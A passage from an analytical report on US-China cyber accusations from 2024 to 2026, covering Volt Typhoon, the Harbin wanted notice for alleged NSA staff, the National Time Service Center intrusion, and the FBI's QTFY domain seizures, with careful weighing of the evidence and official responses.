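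ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, called the claim of American pressure "entirely false and baseless" in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company had removed the addresses and other indicators because later analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a link between the two groups. That would explain the missing list without American pressure, though outsiders cannot check this. CVERC had also cited work by the American security company Trellix, which said CVERC had used the company's blog to support "a false conclusion".

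CVERC also misread Mandiant. CISA had warned that the hackers exploited certain network equipment, and Mandiant had written that it had "not directly observed" Volt Typhoon break into one such product. CVERC thought this contradicted CISA's warning, but Mandiant was describing only what its own analysts had seen, as The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* points out.

These replies removed most of the support for the Dark Power theory, but none of the companies published proof that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. CVERC had started from that lack of proof.

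### From criminals to an American fabrication

CVERC's second report shifted the blame from a criminal gang to US agencies, claiming they had created the Volt Typhoon story to protect Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Its third report, *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), published on 14 October, called Volt Typhoon a "false flag" operation, meaning one designed to look like somebody else's work.

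CVERC's main technical evidence was Marble, a CIA toolkit from the Vault 7 leak. Marble disguises a program's code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. It gave American hackers a way to mislead investigators, but CVERC did not show that anyone had used it in this case. It would also have been of limited use to hackers who mostly relied on their victims' own software.

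CVERC tried to reconcile its two theories by arguing that American agencies could imitate criminal gangs. It also cited leaked documents about the NSA's interception of communications and its hacking in China, France and elsewhere. According to CVERC, the NSA itself used the term "pre-position" for intercepting network equipment on its way to a customer and hiding a backdoor in it. CVERC described this as groundwork for later attack, control and theft. If that is right, both countries hide access in foreign networks for later use, which makes American outrage look less principled but does not disprove the accusation against China.

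SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* treats CVERC's third report mainly as propaganda meant to stir up debate about Section 702, support the removal of Microsoft's products from Chinese government systems, and distract Europeans from recent Chinese espionage. Those motives would not make CVERC's claims false, but its technical evidence had become weaker with each report. CVERC complained that the US government and Microsoft had not responded to its first two reports. If so, each government was refusing to discuss the other's evidence in public.

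### What Wang Lei reportedly said in Geneva

Officials from both countries met privately in Geneva for half a day in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting on 10 April 2025 in *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. Nate Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, led the meeting. About a dozen representatives attended, including people from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and American intelligence agencies.

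The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to pre-position itself in civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would see it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a conflict over the island. They were startled because Chinese officials had previously blamed criminals or accused the United States of imagining things.

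The two sides largely put aside another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, in which hackers had broken into American telephone companies and were able to spy on senior officials. American officials considered it a huge intelligence loss but similar to what the United States does to its adversaries. In 2014 the Justice Department had distinguished commercial theft from ordinary spying, but in Geneva the Americans mainly distinguished spying of any kind from preparation for sabotage.

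The account needs to be treated with caution for several reasons:

- Sources. The Journal relied on current and former American officials whom it did not name. Many other outlets covered the story, but they were repeating the Journal and did not confirm it independently. Some of the sources may have wanted to publicise the threat while the new administration was cutting cybersecurity staff.
- Wording. Neither Wang nor his colleagues said that China was responsible. A former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and the Journal did not quote them. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, put the uncertainty in his title.
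- Authority. Wang was a diplomat, and his listeners could not know how much the military or the MSS had told him. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne told the Journal that an official would probably make such an admission only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. That would make the remark more important, but it is an inference about how Beijing works.
- Confirmation. China has not confirmed the account, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman publicly rejected it.

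Lin Jian rejected the report on 11 April, the day after the Journal published it, according to the Global Times' *'Distortion of facts': Chinese FM refutes report claiming Beijing behind cyberattacks* (2025). In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), he called it "complete disinformation" but did not specifically deny that the meeting had happened. He said that China had briefed the Americans on its agencies' Volt Typhoon reports and had told them on various occasions not to use cyber issues to interfere in China's internal affairs, and that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail.

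Wang probably did link the intrusions to Taiwan in some way. He might simply have denied the hacking and complained about Taiwan a moment later, and the Americans connected the two themselves, but several of them had heard Chinese denials before and thought this was different. It is less certain that he meant to admit responsibility, since not all the Americans in the room heard it that way.

### Why China might hint in private

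A private hint would have suited China's purposes. Hidden access to a power company cannot deter the United States unless American leaders know about it and believe that Beijing controls it. If they thought a criminal gang or a rogue unit was responsible, they would have no reason to change their policy on Taiwan. But a public admission would have meant accepting responsibility for something the Americans had just linked to war, and would have pressured the US president to respond. As the Americans read it, Wang's remark conveyed the threat to officials while leaving China's public denial in place.

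The timing also fits this reading. Both the Biden White House and Donald Trump's transition team received briefings and detailed summaries of the meeting, so a warning about Taiwan would have reached the people about to take office. Cary thought Beijing may have wanted to send the incoming administration a more direct signal.

The vagueness that protected China from a public admission also made the threat less clear. Vague warnings are a poor way to prevent a war because some listeners may miss them. Listeners may also imagine a warning that nobody gave, which could help start a war.

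### How far the case was an open secret

Volt Typhoon met some of the four conditions for a tolerated open secret. It largely met the first, that both sides know, because the United States believed it had identified the attacker and had told China so in public and in private. This condition was weakest on the Chinese side. If American doubts about how much Xi knew were justified, the hackers and their commanders knew much more than the leaders who would have had to manage a crisis.

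The second condition, public silence, had failed by May 2023. Washington had reason to speak publicly about pre-positioning, because thousands of private companies and local utilities run American infrastructure, and they can't remove intruders they have never heard of. Keeping quiet to avoid a confrontation would have left the intruders' access in place.

Third parties also made it difficult for Washington to stay silent. Microsoft and Lumen published their own findings, allied agencies signed the warnings, and Reuters reported the botnet operation before the Justice Department did. Washington welcomed much of this publicity but could not have prevented all of it.

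Events came closer to meeting the fourth condition, a limited response. The publicly known American response in 2023 and 2024 was mainly warnings, technical advice, diplomacy and the clean-up of US routers. The United States may also have retaliated in secret. Lin said in April 2025 that China had complained about American cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure, but he gave no examples and did not connect the attacks to Volt Typhoon.

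The case is therefore closest to accusation without retaliation, with a probable private acknowledgement. It is better evidence about sabotage than the restraint that followed earlier thefts, because the Americans believed that China was preparing to damage civilian infrastructure. But nobody had lost power or water, so a president could respond with only a warning and a meeting, which might be politically impossible after a blackout.

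The acknowledgement stayed private for about four months. Besides the people in the room, officials in two administrations had received accounts of what Wang said, and any of them could talk to a reporter. Once the story was out, its ambiguity quickly disappeared. WLS-AM's *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US* (2025) turned the remarks of a Foreign Ministry official into an admission by "a top Chinese leader". Chinese diplomats now have to expect that any similar hint will reach the American press.

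Still, the leak did not force either government to change its position. Wang had reportedly been so indirect that the ministry could deny everything. The State Department declined to discuss the meeting, saying only that it had told Beijing it would act against Chinese hacking.

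## 2025: China names NSA staff and alleges preparation for sabotage

On 15 April 2025, five days after the Geneva meeting became public, police in the northern Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. In October the MSS accused the NSA of trying to gain the ability to disable a system that distributes China's standard time. Before these accusations, it was mostly the United States that named its rival's individual hackers and accused its rival of preparing for sabotage.

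### Counting attacks by country

CVERC published the first findings about the Games on 3 April, and NetEase's *官方披露!哈尔滨亚冬会遭境外攻击27万次* reproduces them. CVERC counted 270,167 attacks from abroad on the Games' information systems between 26 January and 14 February. American internet addresses accounted for 63% of them and addresses in Singapore for 15%. The most frequent targets were the systems for event information, arrivals and departures, and payment cards. CVERC also counted 37.98 million attacks from the Netherlands and 11.79 million from the United States on critical infrastructure in Heilongjiang, the province around Harbin. None of the attacks had a serious impact on the Games, according to Global Times' *External forces attack China's critical network infrastructure during 9th Asian Winter Games* (2025).

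These counts are poor evidence of who was responsible. An internet address shows which machine sent the traffic but not who controlled the machine. Security teams blocked 12,602 addresses during the Games, and most of the attacks from those addresses came through Digital Ocean, an American company that rents servers to customers worldwide.

CVERC also recognized that an attack's source address may not show the attacker's country. One of its engineers, Du Zhenhua, said that the Dutch traffic was consistent with American agencies using European machines as relays, according to CCTV+'s *China reports foreign cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games computer systems* (2025). That is possible, but someone else could equally have used American machines as relays. If both American and Dutch addresses are treated as signs of American hacking, no count of attacks by country could have cleared the United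 States. The Harbin police later said that the NSA had rented servers in Europe and Asia to hide its role. If so, the attacks from American addresses are the least likely to have been the NSA's.

The totals are also a poor measure of how serious the attacks were. A single Dutch address produced 32.5 million of them, or about 25 a second for two weeks. Scanning software can do that unattended, and a skilled spy would normally avoid attracting so much attention. The attackers' methods, tools, working times and language led CVERC to "highly suspect" American government backing. That was potentially a better argument, but CVERC gave no details that outsiders could check.

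### Three names and two universities

The police went much further than CVERC had twelve days earlier. Kankanews carries their full account, which names Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson as members of TAO. The police said the NSA had tried to steal athletes' personal data before the Games and to disrupt the event once the first ice hockey match began on 3 February. They also accused it of attacking energy, transport, water and telecommunications networks and defence research institutes in the province, partly to cause social disorder. They said the three suspects had taken part in earlier attacks on Huawei and on Chinese infrastructure, but did not connect the three to Northwestern Polytechnical University.

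The police said unnamed "relevant countries" had helped the investigation. They did not explain how they had obtained the names or where they thought the three people were (Bodeen, 2025, *China says it's pursuing 3 alleged U.S. operatives for carrying out cyberattacks*). According to The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games*, the NSA did not respond to questions, and it was unclear whether the three worked for the American government.

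The police also implicated the University of California and Virginia Tech. Their evidence was two partial internet addresses, 169.228.\*.\* and 45.3.\*.\*, which *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025) reported along with the universities' links to the NSA. Each covers 65,536 possible addresses. Even a full address would show only that an attack had passed through a university's network, where thousands of people use computers and an outsider may have taken one over. The NSA had recognised the University of California's teaching in cyber defence and given Virginia Tech money for training, but neither fact suggests that a university attacked a sports event.

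Qihoo 360, which took part in the investigation, described its method only in general terms. xdplus.cn's *哈尔滨公安通缉3名美国特工* (2025) reports that Qihoo's researchers compare an attack with a database of known hackers' habits and look for clues like those CVERC had cited in the university case, such as mistakes and days off. These are normal techniques, but Qihoo did not show how they led to three particular people.

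The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, also said that AI had written some of the attack code and helped find weaknesses (Cui, 2025, *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*). Many kinds of hackers were using AI by then, so this would not identify the NSA even if true.

One police allegation resembled the American accusations about Volt Typhoon. The police said the NSA sent unknown encrypted data to certain Windows computers in the province during the Games, and they suspected that the data was meant to activate backdoors already hidden on them. They did not publish the data or show that any backdoor existed.

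The NSA may well have hacked defence research institutes in Heilongjiang, which are ordinary intelligence targets. It had much less reason to disrupt a regional sports event. The only explanation Bodeen could suggest was that the Americans might have expected China to relax its internet controls for the Games. The published evidence does not establish that the NSA attacked the Games or that the three people took part.

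### How the notice differs from an indictment

The Harbin notice looks more like an FBI wanted poster than an indictment. The heading of *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025) refers to "warrants", but the police had announced only a wanted notice with a reward. In China, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the notice mentioned no charges.

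| | Harbin wanted notice | US indictment of Chinese hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A city police bureau | A grand jury, at prosecutors' request |
| What it contains | Three names, their alleged unit and a short summary of the attacks | Specific offences and usually dated acts by each defendant |
| Legal effect at home | Police can detain the suspects if they find them in China | It opens a criminal case that can go to trial |
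| Legal effect abroad | None unless another country cooperates | Supports extradition requests, which have occasionally succeeded |
| Main audience | The Chinese public, plus foreigners who read state media in English | Courts, allies, victims and other hackers |

The three suspects would still take a serious risk by travelling to China, where espionage can carry life imprisonment or the death penalty (Ali, 2025, *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games*). But NSA staff are probably less likely than Chinese contractors to need to travel to the other country, and fewer governments would arrest them on the way.

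The reward is another reason to doubt that the police expected an arrest. They promised "a certain amount" for useful tips and gave a local telephone number, although few people in Harbin could know where an NSA employee was. Eight days later the FBI appealed for information about the individuals behind Salt Typhoon and also published the notice in Chinese, as *联邦调查局寻求有关中华人民共和国针对美国电信行业的线索* (2025). It cited a State Department reward of up to $10 million and accepted tips through the encrypted messaging service Signal, an offer that might tempt someone inside a Chinese hacking company. Unlike the Harbin police, however, the FBI did not name anyone.

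### Why China began to name people

The MSS had already named three alleged Taiwanese military hackers in September 2024 and four more in March 2025. For the second group, it published photographs, birthdates, identity numbers and job titles, according to Risky Business' *China's MSS doxxes and threatens Taiwanese APT operators*. The Harbin police published much less about the three Americans. The police may have known less, or may have been more careful about exposing a more powerful adversary's staff.

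Some commentators saw the notice as retaliation. Gizmodo's *Beijing Responds to Tariffs by Outing Alleged NSA Hackers by Name* calls it a response to tariffs in its headline, and OODA Loop's *China Ups Its Game against the U.S. by Naming Names* connects it with the Geneva meeting. But CVERC had given its data to the Harbin police by 3 April, when the police promised legal action. That was a week before the Wall Street Journal revealed the meeting, and before the tariff dispute peaked. Either event could have influenced the decision to publish the names, but neither is likely to have started the investigation.

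The American charges of March 2025 are a better candidate. The defendants included two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, and city police bureaus are local arms of that ministry (後藤 and 瀬戸, 2025, *対外工作機関としての中国公安部*). About six weeks after the United States charged Chinese police officers with hacking, a Chinese police bureau accused American intelligence officers of the same thing. The match is suggestive, but there is no public evidence of who decided to make the accusation or why.

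The domestic audience clearly mattered too. MLex's *China issues wanted notice for US NSA agents over Harbin games cyberattacks* (2025) records that the police issued the notice on China's National Security Education Day. On the same day the MSS publicised the case of a government employee who had taped a voice recorder under a chair to spy on secret meetings, and at least one newspaper printed the two stories on the same page. Both taught readers to watch for foreign spies. Qihoo also stood to gain, since it sells security products and the coverage urged infrastructure operators to improve their defences. CVERC had raised a similar suspicion about Microsoft and Lumen in the Volt Typhoon case.

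Deterrence is harder to judge, because the NSA can tell whether the names are right and the public cannot. If they are right, China has warned the agency that its staff can be identified, and the agency will have to find out how. If they are wrong, the agency has learned something about the limits of Chinese investigators. China could also have given the NSA the names privately if its main aim was deterrence.

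Rafe Pilling of the security company Secureworks, quoted on Slashdot, thought that China was experimenting with the American policy of "name and shame". His view best explains the form of the notice, and a later case supports it. Asia News Network's *China police reward tips to capture 20 Taiwan suspects in cyberattack* (2025) reported that in June 2025 police in Guangzhou put 20 Taiwanese on a wanted list over an attack on a technology company. This time they set the reward at 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, which Hioe (2025) called "paltry". The March charges are the most plausible trigger for China's first use of the method against Americans in April, since imitation does not explain the timing. The MSS named no individuals in its next major accusation against the NSA, so naming Americans had not become routine.

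### The National Time Service Center

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an generates and broadcasts Beijing Time, China's standard time, and contributes data to the international standard, Coordinated Universal Time. The armed forces depend on accurate time, and mobile networks, power grids and financial systems need clocks that agree to within tiny fractions of a second. Most of these systems can take the time from navigation satellites, but an enemy can jam the signals, so the centre has built a high-precision timing system on the ground. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* compares this system to a backup for China's satellite navigation.

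On 19 October 2025 the MSS said on WeChat that the NSA had broken into the centre. According to the ministry, the hackers started with employees' phones in 2022, entered the centre's computers in 2023, and then used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" on its internal networks until June 2024. The ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in the post, according to *China accuses US of cyberattack on national time center*, an Associated Press report carried by Castanet.

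Another Chinese agency published technical details the same day. It was CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which is separate from CVERC. Foreign reporters could easily miss its report, and The Record had to correct an early version of its article that said there was no evidence. CNCERT's text, in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*, describes the operation in four stages:

1. From March 2022 the hackers stole messages, contacts, photographs and locations from more than ten phones. Through a network administrator's phone they obtained the password to an office computer, and between April and August 2023 they logged in to it more than 80 times.
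2. In August 2023 they put an early version of a tool called Back_eleven on a computer used to manage the network. They had to switch off its antivirus software before each use.
3. In March and April 2024 they installed better tools, which could hide in the system and send data out through four layers of encryption.
4. In May and June 2024 they moved on to a firewall and to the server that checked users' logins, and stole data from that server.

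CNCERT's total of 42 includes modules and malicious files as well as complete tools. Of the three main tools, one kept the hackers' access open, one carried their traffic, and one stole data using 25 modules. CNCERT called the operation careful and well hidden but said the NSA's technology lacked innovation.

CNCERT attributed the hacking to the NSA mainly because the data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA platform that the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2017. As with the tools in the university case, the resemblance is much stronger evidence if the code predates the leak. CNCERT dated the new modules to between 2016 and 2018, so some may predate it, although a programmer can falsify such dates. CNCERT also linked the thefts from phones to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky exposed in 2023 without saying who ran it.

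CNCERT's evidence is better than what CVERC published about the university in 2022, because it gives the year of each stage and lists some of the servers that controlled the malware. Its dates differ from the ministry's by a day for the first phone attack and a week for the first login, but these differences do not change the overall account. No ally or private company has confirmed the intrusion at the centre. The NSA's involvement is still likely, given the tools and the centre's military importance.

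### Spying on the clocks or preparing to stop them

The MSS accused the NSA not only of spying but also of trying to plant capabilities in the ground-based timing system to paralyse or destroy it, according to CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025). The ministry warned of failures in communications, finance, power and transport, and even of failed space launches. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) also reports its warning that the disruption could spread abroad and cause "international time chaos".

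CNCERT's account supports the allegation of theft much better than the allegation of attempted sabotage. CNCERT explains how the hackers took passwords and data, but says only that they "attempted" to attack the timing system. All three main tools were for keeping access or stealing information, and CNCERT described no destructive code. The American agencies had no destructive code to show in the Volt Typhoon case either, but they described hackers who had moved towards control equipment and in one case entered it. The hackers in CNCERT's account got as far as a login server and a firewall, which could have led them to secrets or to the timing equipment.

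The choice of target is also weaker evidence of preparation for sabotage in the Chinese case than in the American one. Unlike a small water utility, a centre that provides precise time to China's armed forces holds plenty of information that a foreign intelligence service would want. But the ground-based system would matter most if the satellites were jammed, which is likely to happen only in a war, so an American military planner would have an obvious reason to want a way to switch it off. Preparation for sabotage is plausible, but the published evidence fits espionage at least as well.

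Beijing had good political reasons to choose the more serious reading, preparation for sabotage. The ministry complained in its post that the United States "is accusing others of what it does itself", which is true only if the NSA was doing what Washington had accused Volt Typhoon of doing. If both governments plant hidden access in each other's infrastructure, an American demand that China stop looks self-serving. The accusation also drew attention away from a joint advisory of August 2025, in which more than a dozen countries had blamed three Chinese companies for espionage.

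China was freer to keep quiet than the United States was over Volt Typhoon, because it did not have thousands of private companies to warn. The MSS was dealing with one state institute, which by its own account it had already helped to cut off the attack. The last theft CNCERT dated was in July 2024, so China either discovered the operation late or kept it secret for some time, possibly more than a year. No foreign government or security company had revealed the intrusion, and China made the accusation public without any visible outside pressure.

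### What the United States protects by not answering

In April the US embassy in Beijing did not respond to questions about the Harbin notice, according to Chen, Master and Lee in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. In October it replied to the Associated Press but did not address the accusation about the time centre, and called Chinese hacking the most active and persistent threat to the American government and companies. An NSA official told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. The US neither confirmed nor denied the accusations in any of these cases, whereas China usually denies those made against it.

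Washington would find a blanket denial hard to sustain. The United States openly runs intelligence agencies, regulates them by law and considers espionage legitimate. Few people would believe that it never hacks China, particularly after Snowden's leaks.

A more specific denial would be more believable, but it could reveal secrets. Suppose the NSA spied on the time centre but never planned to damage it. The agency could not convincingly deny planning sabotage without explaining what it was doing there, which would mean admitting to the break-in. Chinese officials could then use the admission and still reject the explanation. Any detailed correction would also show Chinese investigators which of their findings were right.

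If the NSA denied employing three people whom China had misidentified, its silence the next time China named someone would suggest that China had got the names right. This applies Perina's argument about selective denials to people. By never commenting, the agency protects employees whom China identifies correctly, but it leaves anyone named by mistake without an official defence.

Silence also protects the NSA's credibility. The agency needs other governments and companies to believe it when it accuses China, as it did in joint warnings in August and December 2025. They would be less likely to believe it if leaked documents showed, even years later, that it had falsely denied its own operations.

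Not responding may even help the United States deter China. Chinese leaders now have to consider that the United States might be able to interfere with their timing system in a war, whether or not it can, and a denial they believed would remove that doubt. Wang Lei's reported hint in Geneva may have served a similar purpose for China, but the Americans did not have to hint because the MSS had already described the threat.

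That doubt could also be dangerous. If the NSA was only spying, its silence lets Chinese officials believe that it was preparing an attack, and in a crisis they might act early because they expect their clocks to fail. American officials could try to reassure them privately, but after the leak from Geneva neither government can count on such a conversation staying secret.

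## 2025 and 2026: accusation and restraint while the two governments negotiate

By 2025 each government had publicly accused the other of espionage, and by October of that year each had also accused the other of preparing for sabotage. They were also negotiating, first over trade and later over AI, and a government that wants a deal has a reason to withhold some accusations. American agencies still published accusations throughout the negotiations. Restraint showed most clearly in the penalties that might have followed those accusations.

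### Salt Typhoon and the sanctions that did not follow

The biggest American accusation of the period concerned Salt Typhoon, the hackers who had broken into telephone companies. In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said the hackers had affected at least eight of these companies in the United States and dozens of countries, Fortune (2024) reported. The White House warned that both numbers could rise. The break-ins gave officials in Beijing access to the texts and calls of an unknown number of Americans.

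American officials privately considered this espionage similar to their own work. But as with Volt Typhoon, they had a practical reason to publicise it, because the affected companies needed to know what to look for. In the August 2025 advisory, agencies from more than a dozen countries described the hackers' methods and blamed three Chinese companies. The warning was nearly unavoidable, but the agencies could have issued it without blaming anyone.

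President Trump had taken a more relaxed view that summer, saying when asked about Chinese hacking that the United States does the same to China. He did not name an operation, so he confirmed none of the Chinese reports about the NSA. But he also ignored the distinctions that earlier administrations had drawn between ordinary spying and commercial theft, and between spying and preparing for sabotage. American agencies still accused China in the August advisory.

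The stronger sign of restraint came late in 2025, when press reports said the administration had held back sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce with China. If the reports are right, this repeated what happened in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged the APT10 hackers but the Treasury objected to sanctions during a trade dispute. Both times the government made its accusation public but withheld sanctions. Many agencies can make accusations, and an advisory does little economic harm. Sanctions can damage a trade deal, and the White House can control them more easily.

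Beijing may be able to notice this kind of restraint even when nobody announces it, because a government that can read its rival's draft plans can see which ones are dropped. The hackers who broke into the Treasury in late 2024 reached its sanctions office, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers breached US Treasury's sanctions office*, which cites the Washington Post. The Post's sources thought China would be especially interested in which Chinese companies and organisations the United States was considering sanctioning. There is no public evidence that the hackers learned of the later plans.

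Security companies also decide how much to say. In a report covered by Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Palo Alto Networks noted that one group of hackers operated in a time zone that includes China and turned its attention to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. Outside researchers said they had seen similar activity and attributed it to Chinese state espionage. Once a company publishes such clues, others can name the state, regardless of what the two governments prefer.

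### The QTFY seizures

American officials made another detailed accusation on 26 August 2026, about a month before Trump and Xi met. The Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) announced that the government had seized internet domains behind two hacking tools, QScan and QTRouter. It said a "state-sponsored" group called QTFY had created and operated both, and that the group worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

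QScan searched the internet for vulnerable routers, cameras and other household devices and broke into them automatically. QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through those devices, along with rented servers and commercial relay services, so that an attack from China seemed to come from somewhere near the victim. On a single day in 2024, one part of the system processed more than two million scanning and break-in tasks, according to The Bureau's detailed account of the FBI's affidavit. The company used the system itself and sold access to others. Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, said the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*.

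The investigation began in August 2019, when someone twice tried to break into a NASA server through a flaw NASA had already fixed. The FBI traced the attack to a rented internet address, and the rental account to a man in Changsha and two Gmail addresses. Search warrants served on Google in 2020 and 2021 turned up five connected accounts. Some shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies, which suggested the same person used them. The accounts also held years of complaints from organisations the hackers had attacked through rented servers, including one from an Ohio medical centre that called it "just wrong" to attack healthcare in a pandemic.

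The hackers later had more success. In May 2024, days after a flaw in a Check Point security product became public, they used it to steal configuration files and account details from more than 300 organisations. That September they used a previously unknown flaw in an Ivanti product to enter three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), another health agency and a company that makes security devices. Investigators linked those break-ins to one internet address. A month later, one of the domains the government has now seized pointed to the same address.

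The domains were qt-team.com, qtproxy.xyz and qt-proxy.org. The programmers had written them into both tools, which used them to communicate and to check users' identities, so the FBI could disable the tools by taking the domains. The legal basis was American money laundering law, which allows the government to take property bought with an international payment meant to promote certain crimes, including hacking. The payments were small. Somebody in China paid a company in Phoenix $85.70 through PayPal to register qt-team.com.

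The link to the Chinese government also depends on payments. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reported that, according to the affidavit, the MSS paid Nanjing Xinjiuwei, which the FBI took as a sign that the company hacked "on behalf of" China. Some of the hackers were former PLA members who used their military connections to win contracts. This is better evidence of a government link than an internet address's location, but as with i-Soon, a payment does not show that the ministry ordered any particular break-in. The FBI said QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government. The Bureau gives two of the domain fees to the cent but no amounts or dates for the ministry's payments.

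The reported break-ins were for espionage, although the Justice Department put "critical infrastructure" in its headline. The group scanned power and telecommunications companies and targeted a water district. But Damon Rouse, a researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, called the activity "a classic espionage campaign" and said his team had seen no destructive components (Cybersecurity Dive). Lumen could see only part of the activity, but the public evidence that these hackers were preparing for sabotage is much weaker than in the Volt Typhoon case.

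The timing suggests that the accusation was neither automatic nor closely tied to diplomacy. The FBI had connected the NASA attempts to accounts in China by early 2021 but did not announce the case for another five years. Investigators may have waited to identify more victims, or to find domains whose loss would disable the tools. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Lumen had tracked the activity for more than 18 months and had given information to law enforcement. So both a government and a company can keep quiet for a long time when doing so helps an investigation.

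By the time the FBI acted, staying silent was no longer practical, because a seized domain displays an FBI notice and the affidavit submitted to the judge has to explain who the hackers are. Officials might have been able to delay the announcement until after Trump's summit with Xi, but they did not. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, linked the operation to the president's own policy, saying that it supported "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America".

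### From "victims" to "targets"

The original announcement listed seven federal bodies "among the victims" of QTFY. On 28 August the Justice Department changed this to "among the targets" and added a note that the release now accurately reflected the affidavit. Vicens and Satter (2026) report in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* that the department said hackers had targeted all the agencies but compromised only some. The table compares the first announcement with what the affidavit and a joint advisory reportedly describe.

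| Federal body | First announcement | Reported in the affidavit or advisory |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Victim | Attempts in 2019 failed |
| Senate | Victim | An attempt in March 2026 failed |
| Federal Reserve | Victim | Targeted; no break-in described |
| Justice Department | Victim | Targeted; no break-in described |
| Department of Energy | Victim | Break-ins at three laboratories in September 2024 |
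| NIH | Victim | Break-in in September 2024 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Victim | Break-in at one of its agencies besides NIH in September 2024 |

By then the error had spread. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) had reported on the first evening that hackers had broken into "every branch of the federal government" and gained access to the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, points out that foreign hackers target federal agencies almost routinely, while a successful break-in affects everyone whose data the agency holds. She says federal announcements about hacking are rarely corrected in this way.

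The mistake does not undermine the rest of the case, since the affidavit was worded more carefully than the press release and described several real break-ins. Publishing the sworn document alongside the accusation was useful because anyone could compare the two. CVERC published no equivalent with its reports on Northwestern Polytechnical University. The episode also shows how easily officials can overstate an attack, even after a seven-year investigation. After an act of sabotage they would have much less time, and leaders might have to decide how to respond before anyone corrected the first account.

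### Lin Jian's reply

China's Foreign Ministry answered on 27 August, the day before the correction. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes spokesman Lin Jian at length, and *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (Global Times, 2026) gives another English version of the same remarks. The table presents his remarks in order, in Feng's wording.

| What Lin said | What it denies | What it leaves open |
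|---|---|---|
| "We note the relevant reports." | Nothing | Everything |
| China "firmly opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law" | Nothing specific; it describes a policy | Whether the ministry paid the company, and whether Chinese law treats authorised intelligence work as hacking |
| China opposes "spreading disinformation for political agendas" | By implication, that the accusation is true | Which parts are false |
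| The American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" | That the United States has proved its case | Whether the company did the hacking |
| The United States is the largest "hacking empire" | Nothing | The whole American accusation |
| The NSA attacked the time centre and prepared to disrupt it, and the United States "has never made a response" | Nothing | The whole American accusation |
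| Both countries should handle the risks through "equal-footed dialogue" | Nothing | What China would discuss |

The fourth statement comes closest to a denial. In Feng's version, it is mainly a complaint about evidence and morality. In the other version, the American statement "turns facts on their head", which sounds more like a claim that the hacking did not happen. Neither version mentions Nanjing Xinjiuwei, the ministry's payments, the seized domains or any of the break-ins. Lin's reply is therefore both a blanket denial and a counter-accusation.

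Unlike China's claim in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, Lin's reply gave researchers nothing to check, but this caution also left an error in the first American announcement unchallenged. Lin complained that the whole statement lacked evidence but did not point to the claim about NASA, the one that the Justice Department was about to withdraw. A careful reader of the affidavit could have found the error, since a footnote said that the attempt on NASA had failed.

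The general part of China's reply is a standard formula. After the Treasury break-in, a Chinese statement said that China "combats all forms of cyberattacks" and did not directly address the reported targets. In January 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese hackers had compromised the email of congressional staff. Spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that China had "always opposed and lawfully combated hacker activities" and opposed false information even more, according to Reuters' *China against ‘political disinformation’ about US government email breach* (2026). Because the wording barely changes from case to case, outsiders can infer as little from it as from the NSA's refusals to comment.

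The Chinese embassy in Washington stressed commerce instead. Replying to the first announcement, its spokesperson accused the United States of using national security as a pretext for "discriminatory restrictions on Chinese companies". In the remarks that Vicens and Satter quote, the spokesperson defended Chinese companies in general but did not say that this one was innocent.

Lin's most important response to the American case was to bring up the National Time Service Center, where China says the United States was preparing for large-scale sabotage. The American case was about stolen information, so if listeners accept the comparison, the offence China alleges is worse. His complaint about American silence was fair, but his complaint about evidence was less consistent, because the FBI's affidavit was at least as detailed as what China had published about the time centre.

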